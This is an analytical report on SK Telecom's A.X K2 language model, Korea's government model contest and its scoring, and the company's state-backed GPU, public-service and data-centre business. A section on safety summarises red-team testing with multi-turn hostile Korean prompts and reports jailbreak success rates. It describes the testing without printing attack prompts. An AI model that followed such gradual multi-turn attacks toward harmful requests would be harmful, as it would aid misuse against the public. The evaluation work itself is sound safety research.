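A.X K2 matches good open models in mathematics and Korean but is well behind them on multi-step tasks. It came last of the seven models compared on both BrowseComp and Terminal Bench. The comparison also somewhat favors A.X K2, because SK Telecom used the smaller DeepSeek-V4 Flash here, although it tested the larger V4 Pro elsewhere in its report, and developers have released stronger open models since July.

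SK Telecom's figures need some care. Yun (2026), in *SKT’s A.X K2 Outperforms Chinese Models in Math and Korean*, and 안 both gave the average gain over A.X K1 as 32.2 percentage points across 14 tests. The scores on the company's model card give an average gain of 18.2 points, which is 32.2 percent of A.X K1's average, so someone seems to have confused percent with percentage points. Results also vary with the testing set-up. SK Telecom gave A.X K1 a score of 36.0 on a long-document test in January but 26.0 on the same test in the later report. The lower score makes A.X K2's improvement look larger. On another long-text test, the company removed questions containing Chinese characters, which lifted A.X K2 from third to second among four models, though it disclosed both results.

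SK Telecom admits that A.X K2 is only moderately capable as an agent, a model that plans and carries out tasks with software tools, and that a bigger computing budget would have produced a better model. A.X K2 handles only text, although SK Telecom's *SKT Consortium Advances to Phase 2 of Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project* included image recognition in the plans for the second round, along with significantly more training data.

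### How the August 2026 scores came out

The ministry allotted 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to expert judgement and 25 to user ratings. Of the benchmark points, 25 depended on Artificial Analysis's overall index and 15 on a test by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body. Professional users of AI could award up to 15 of the user points. A panel of 200 citizens, which the ministry selected to match the population by sex and age, could award up to 10.

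최, 안 and 서 (2026) published the full results in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*. The last column shows what the totals would have been with illustrative weights of 60, 25 and 15.

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total | Total at 60/25/15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 | 65.7 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 | 65.7 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 | 63.3 |
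| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 | 64.7 |

Motif's model scored highest of the four on the Artificial Analysis index, with 47 points against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG (Kim, 2026, *SKT Passes Second Round of Dokpamo*; Lee). It ranked tenth in the world. SK Telecom's score was only 74 percent of Motif's, so A.X K2 is far from the project's 95 percent target by this measure. But the ministry appears to have converted each index point into a quarter of a contest point, so Motif's 12-point lead over SK Telecom was worth only about three contest points. SK Telecom led Motif by five contest points among users.

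The elimination depended on the weights. Motif would have displaced LG if benchmarks had counted for 60 percent, experts for 25 and users for 15. If experts and users had kept their ratio of 35 to 25, Motif would have passed LG once benchmarks counted for about 55 percent of the total. SK Telecom's place was much safer. It matched LG's combined score of 48.4 from experts and users and did better on benchmarks, so it would have stayed ahead of LG at any benchmark weight. However, the teams knew the weights beforehand and might have built different models under other rules.

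Motif accepted the result at first, then objected nine days later but said it would not return to the contest (유 (2026), in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*). It argued that it had lost despite having the best rating from Artificial Analysis. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, replied that the ministry had raised the points experts could award for usability from 10 to 15 and let users award 25 because the project exists to produce models people will use. He added that the companies had agreed to this in advance (서 (2026), in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*). The ministry dismissed the objection on 11 September.

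Advance agreement is a good answer to a complaint about procedure, which the ministry's review mainly examined, but it doesn't show that the scoring weights were sensible. If the main reason for building a Korean model is to be able to train the next one, a user's impression of a chatbot is weak evidence of that ability. Park Seung-hee, an executive at the software company Nara Knowledge Information, noted that user scores also depend on the interface and external tools around a model. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University wanted reproducible measures of usability, such as response time and running cost. But he also opposed giving an index like Artificial Analysis's more than 20 to 30 percent of the marks, because Korea would then be spending its budget to raise its rank on a foreign leaderboard (서 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*). The ministry's 25 percent was within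 that range.

### Safety and the red-team data

Safety played a small and unclear part in the scoring. In the first round, the NIA test covered reliability and safety along with mathematics, knowledge and long texts, and A.X K1 tied with LG for first place with 9.2 out of 10. In August, SK Telecom again had the best NIA score, 13.4 out of 15. The ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management, but the published scores don't list safety separately, so outsiders cannot tell how much it counted.

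The SKT consortium did more safety work than the contest visibly rewarded. SelectStar reviewed the quality of the red-team data used in training. Red-teaming means attacking a model with prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. In the final stage of training, SK Telecom rewarded the model for answering such prompts safely. It then tested A.X K2 with 224 hostile Korean prompts, most of them conversations that build up to a harmful request over several messages, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether each attack had worked.

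| Successful attacks, percent | A.X K2 | A.X K1 | Qwen3.5 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning off | 12.1 | 59.4 | 21.9 | 66.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning on | 33.9 | 65.2 | 21.0 | 40.6 |

This is a large improvement on A.X K1, but with reasoning on, attackers succeeded more often than they did against Qwen. In the malicious use category, they succeeded 52.6 percent of the time. SK Telecom also measured its main benchmark results with reasoning on, so the model is less protected when it performs as advertised. The company's staff wrote many of the test prompts, which may favour a model trained on similar material. SK Telecom acknowledges in its model card that it ran no dedicated test for bias (SK Telecom).

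### The third evaluation

The third round began in September 2026 and runs until the end of January. The ministry expects to finish the evaluation in mid-February 2027 and keep two of the three teams, which will receive a fourth round of support. In July the plan was to choose them by the end of 2026. Ryu told 이 that the ministry was still discussing the criteria with the companies and would ask each to confirm in writing that it had understood them, presumably to avoid another dispute like Motif's.

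Kim Kyung-man has said that agents, difficult reasoning and coding became far more important worldwide during the second evaluation, and that the new criteria should reflect this. Such a change would give more weight to the areas where SK Telecom is weakest. Kim Tae-yoon plans a successor with around a trillion parameters and more training as an agent. Judging by the August results, the training looks more urgent than the parameter count.

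## What SK Telecom gets from the policy and what it supplies

SK Telecom's dealings with the state go beyond the model contest. The company also rents out GPUs that other teams in the contest use, runs one of the three AI for All services and has supplied a model to the defence ministry. It is also investing its own money in data centres. 안 (2026) noted in *'독파모 평가 1위' 이어 '모두의 AI'까지…SKT, 정부 AI 사업서 '존재감'* that SK Telecom was the only company to lead a bid in all three of the science ministry's programmes (the contest, AI for All and a cybersecurity model).

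| SK Telecom's role | Programme and date | Amount | Does cash change hands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Model contest, 2026 | Probably about 768 B200s in the first half and 1,000 in the second | No, GPU time |
| Recipient and operator | AI for All, 2026 | 128 or 256 B200s for its consortium | No, GPU time |
| Recipient and operator | AI for All, 2027 | 10 billion won for its consortium, plus a share of 170 billion for GPU rental | Yes for the 10 billion |
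| Seller | Haein GPU cluster, used in the model contest since August 2025 | No price given | Almost certainly |
| Supplier | A.X K1 for the defence ministry, 2026 | No price given | Unclear |
| Investor | SK Hyper, data-centre development, to 2030 | 750 billion won | Yes, from SK Telecom |
| Majority owner | SK Horizon, data centres and undersea cables, from early 2027 | More than 3 trillion won from outside investors | Yes, from private investors |

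The 2027 budget gives a rough idea of what the GPU time is worth. It sets aside about 170 billion won to rent some 2,000 B200s for AI for All, or 85 million won per chip per year. At that rate, a team in the model contest received GPU time worth about 75 billion won in 2026. SK Telecom's AI for All chips would add 4 to 7 billion won for the last four months of the year. These sums are what the company would have paid to rent the chips, and the state's own costs may be lower.

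### Renting GPUs to the state

SK Telecom opened Haein, a cluster of more than 1,000 B200 chips in Seoul, on 1 August 2025. Customers rent part of it by the job instead of buying chips. The company's software can isolate a section for one customer in under an hour, instead of the days or weeks that physical separation would take, according to SK Telecom's *SKT's Haein Gains Momentum as a Core Driver of Korea's AI Strategy* (2026). The government chose Haein for the model project in the month it opened. The cluster supplies computing power to companies taking part in the contest (서, 2026, *英 텔레콤TV, SKT AI 팩토리 주목…"국가 AI 인프라 백본 역할"*), so SK Telecom has been competing with some of its own customers.

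The company's release doesn't mention payment. Either the ministry or the teams presumably paid, since Haein is a commercial service and it would be strange for SK Telecom to lend chips to its rivals for free. At the 2027 rate, a fully rented cluster would bring in about 85 billion won a year. The contest could account for anything from a small part to nearly all of that.

SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on H200s, an older type than Haein's B200s, and added 512 more H200s after several days. A company can do that more easily with machines it controls than with a fixed allocation from a ministry, which suggests that SK Telecom obtained the chips for A.X K1 itself. The earliest GPUs from the state that can be dated with any confidence are the B200s of early 2026, after SK Telecom had finished the model. By then, state support was large enough to cover the 512 B200s the company used to train A.X K2.

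Haein may also bring SK Telecom other public-sector business. In July 2026 it became the first AI cloud running on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, to obtain the state's cloud security certificate. SK Telecom is using the certificate to seek customers among public bodies and financial firms (서 (2026), in *SKT, 블랙웰 GPU 클러스터 '해인' CSAP 인증 획득*).

### AI for All

On 28 August 2026 the science ministry chose consortia led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao from six applicants to run AI for All. KT is a rival telecom company, and Kakao runs the country's main messaging app. The three share 512 B200s in 2026, with 256 going to the top-ranked consortium and 128 to each of the others. The ministry withheld the ranking at the applicants' request (안 and 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수 [종합]*), so SK Telecom's share is not public.

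The 2027 budget gives the programme 250 billion won. Kim Kyung-man of the science ministry said 170 billion is for GPU rental, 30 billion is direct aid split equally among the consortia, and 50 billion is for AI agents (안 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 하나로 묶일까…정부 "공동 브랜드·접점 검토"*). The consortia can spend the direct aid on running their systems and working with their partners. If the ministry rents some of the GPUs from Haein, SK Telecom will be a paid supplier to this programme too.

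SK Telecom's service will run mainly on A.X K2 and is meant to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Users should be able to obtain 83 kinds of official certificate, look up their medical history and book a doctor's appointment. People who struggle with apps will be able to reach the service by phone or text message. Carrying out tasks is an ambitious use for A.X K2, since the model did worst on multi-step tasks in testing.

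The operators must use Korean models that meet the contest's standard for at least half of their model use, and other companies' Korean models for at least 30 percent, according to 이 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] SKT, 몸집·현장력 갖췄다…'모두의 AI' 출사표*. SK Telecom will therefore also use models from Upstage, LG and Motif. The ministry had eliminated Motif's model from the contest ten days before it chose the operators.

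The service is not open to the public yet. A closed test began on 16 October, and the ministry has set the launch for 15 December, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026). There are no public usage figures. SK Telecom wants 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026, just over two weeks after the launch, and about 10 million in 2027. The ministry believes that 2,000 B200s can serve 10 million people a day across all three services. At full use, the 250 billion won would be 25,000 won a year per daily user, which is cheap if people find the services useful. But people can already use foreign chatbots, and a Kakao executive admitted at the same briefing as Kim that Korean services would struggle to beat American ones on performance alone for now.

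### Cybersecurity and defence

SK Telecom also bid to build a cybersecurity model for the science ministry. It brought in Upstage, nine security companies and two universities. SK Telecom and Upstage would have built on their contest models, the security companies would have supplied data from real attacks, and the universities would have tested the result independently (서 (2026), in *SKT·업스테이지, '사이버 보안 특화 AI' 개발 맞손…보안 9개사 참여*).

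On 3 September the ministry rejected SK Telecom's bid for the cybersecurity AI model project and chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud, which it had removed from the model contest in January (The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026)). The winner gets 256 B200 GPUs for ten months, worth about 18 billion won at the AI for All rate. Naver is committing 4,000 of its own GPUs, which it values at about 200 billion won (장 (2026), in *[인터뷰] 2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현…"AI 보안 주권 지킬 것"*), far more than the state is contributing. The result is some evidence that SK Telecom does not win everything it applies for.

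SK Telecom has had more success with the military. It worked with the defence ministry to produce three compressed versions of A.X K1, which store the model's weights less precisely so that it needs less memory. Units of the army, navy, air force and marines are due to use them, and SK Telecom hopes to supply A.X K2 as well. Its policy is to run models for defence customers on closed internal systems, so that secret data never leave the organisation. Accounts of the project do not mention a price. Because A.X K1 is free to download, any payment would be for compression and support, not for the model itself.

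This is one of the better arguments for a Korean model. A military might reasonably distrust a Chinese open-weight model because it cannot examine how the model was trained, even though it could run that model on a closed network too.

### SK Telecom's own money and its plans for 2027

SK Telecom's largest AI investments are in data centres. In July 2026 it set up a wholly owned company, SK Hyper, to find sites and develop them, and promised it 750 billion won by 2030 (서 (2026), in *SKT "AI 경쟁은 인프라 경쟁..2~3년이 골든타임"*). It is also moving the existing data centres and undersea cables of its subsidiary SK Broadband into a new company, SK Horizon. SK Telecom will keep 51 percent of SK Horizon, and the American investment firm KKR and a Korean consortium of IMM Investment and Stonebridge Capital will take the rest (박 (2026), in *막대한 AI 인프라 투자 규모…GSMA가 SKT 주목한 이유*).

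The state has a looser link to this business. The National Growth Fund is not among the named investors in either company, though SK Telecom's chief executive, Jung Jai-hun, has presented investment plans at a meeting chaired by President Lee. An analyst on a podcast by GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' association, listed national goals and support among the conditions for copying SK Telecom's approach. Much of the capacity may also have little to do with Korean models, because SK Hyper is courting large foreign technology companies and SK Telecom has been discussing a data centre in the south-west with OpenAI. If that centre were devoted to OpenAI's models, it would be sovereign only in the sense of being in Korea.

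The memorandum that SK Telecom signed with Nvidia and the Korean chip designer Rebellions on 9 November 2026 fits the policy more closely. It is an agreement to supply what SK Telecom calls "sovereign tokens". AI providers usually charge by the token, and these would come from Korean models running in Korean data centres. Rebellions will develop the processor, Nvidia will provide the technology to connect it to Nvidia's GPUs, and SK Telecom will run the combined system. Public bodies and companies could send requests to the models over the network without buying chips (안, 박 and 권 (2026), in *SKT, 엔비디아 GPU·리벨리온 NPU 결합⋯"소버린 AI 토큰 공급"(종합)*). The reports give no sum or delivery date.

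The agreement would give Rebellions a large customer and reduce the need for Nvidia's processors, but it would tie the Korean chip to Nvidia's connections and server designs. Rebellions' chief executive, Park Sung-hyun, argues that Korea need not make every part itself and that copying Nvidia's system would take three or four years and a lot of capital. His position is close to Ha Jung-woo's definition of sovereignty and has the same weakness, because Korea would fill the gap with parts from Nvidia, the supplier it most depends on.

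SK Telecom aims to start earning revenue from its own AI in 2027 (조 (2026), in *독자 AI 키운 SKT, 내년엔 수익화…통신 결합해 외산 AI와 차별화*). So far, many of the uses it reports for A.X K2 are trials, such as one at a steel plant, or are inside SK Group, where the chipmaker SK hynix uses a light version in its office tools. On 3 December 2026 SK Telecom merged its telecom and AI units, which it had separated only a year earlier, under Han Myung-jin, who previously ran the telecom side. One division will handle AI for All, the contest model and the frontier AI programme, which suggests that the company intends to compete for the state's equity. The data-centre business reports directly to Jung (박 (2026), in *SKT, 따로 돌던 '성장기어' 하나로…통신-AI 묶어 성장 가속*).

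### Did the policy make SK Telecom a model developer?

The claim that the policy made SK Telecom a serious model builder depends on three premises. They are that the company was not seriously building models before Lee took office, that the government's contest led it to build much larger ones, and that it could not or would not have done so without state help.

SK Telecom was developing language models before Lee's government took office. It published KoBERT, a small Korean model, in 2019. It released A.X 4.0 and A.X 3.1 in July 2025, a month after Lee's election and a month before the ministry picked its teams, so most of the work on them must have been done before the election. Work on Haein must also have started before then, because ordering and installing a thousand of Nvidia's newest GPUs takes more than eight weeks.

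The evidence that the contest affected the model's size is much stronger. SK Telecom announced the 519-billion-parameter A.X K1 less than five months after it entered. The contest gave it a deadline, a rule against starting from foreign weights and a reason to impress the assessors. Without that rule, extending Qwen, as it had for A.X 4.0, would have been cheaper. SK Telecom may have already planned a model of this size, but the timing makes the contest the more likely cause.

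Whether SK Telecom needed the help is harder to judge. It probably trained A.X K1 without state GPUs, which suggests that it did not. Renting 512 B200s for the 70 days of A.X K2's training would have cost only about 8 billion won at the AI for All rate, roughly one percent of what the company has promised SK Hyper. However, that figure excludes staff, data, failed experiments and the later stages of training. In an interview with SK Telecom's Kim Tae-yoon, 정 (2026) put the consortium at about 220 people. Even if SK Telecom could afford to train a model, it might not have wanted to pay for one itself. A company may spend heavily on data centres because it expects tenants, yet see no profit in a Korean language model.

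The rival reading is that the state paid for part of a strategy already under way. This explains Haein, the July 2025 models and the data centres better than the first claim does. It is less convincing for A.X K1 and A.X K2, because their size and method closely follow the contest. Most plausibly, SK Telecom would have kept developing models without state support, but they would have been smaller or started from foreign weights.

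The third evaluation may provide a better test of whether SK Telecom needs the state's help. If the ministry eliminates the company in February 2027 and it still trains its planned trillion-parameter model, that help was probably not essential. Naver kept investing after its elimination, though partly to win another state project.

### The advantage of large firms

Smaller firms' complaint that state aid goes to a few big companies also applies to AI for All, since large companies lead all three consortia. Kim Kyung-man expects the ministry to distribute GPU money according to actual use once it has seen the figures in about March 2027. This would favour an operator like SK Telecom, which can promote its service to 23 million subscribers and would then get more computing to improve it. Apart from the aid, the projects give the telecom companies a chance to prove their technology on a large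 scale and gain a foothold in public and private markets, according to *'경쟁 우위' vs '절치부심'···통신3사, '모두의 AI'로 2차전* (김, 2026).

The reply is that a service for the whole population needs operators who can reach everyone, and that the rules make those operators share with other companies. SK Telecom has 20 companies in its consortium and agreements with 11 more, and the 30 percent requirement brings users to start-ups such as Upstage and Motif, which would have trouble finding them alone. The terms were also not generous enough to attract every large company. Naver stayed out, reportedly because it expected limited returns on the required investment (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*).

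This is a fair argument for choosing large operators, but a weaker one for allocating GPU funding according to use. A start-up whose model runs inside SK Telecom's service gains users but not customers, because SK Telecom keeps the accounts and handles the billing. Ko Byoung-chul's proposal to reserve a fixed share of GPUs for small companies and universities would help with this problem, with little harm to the service.
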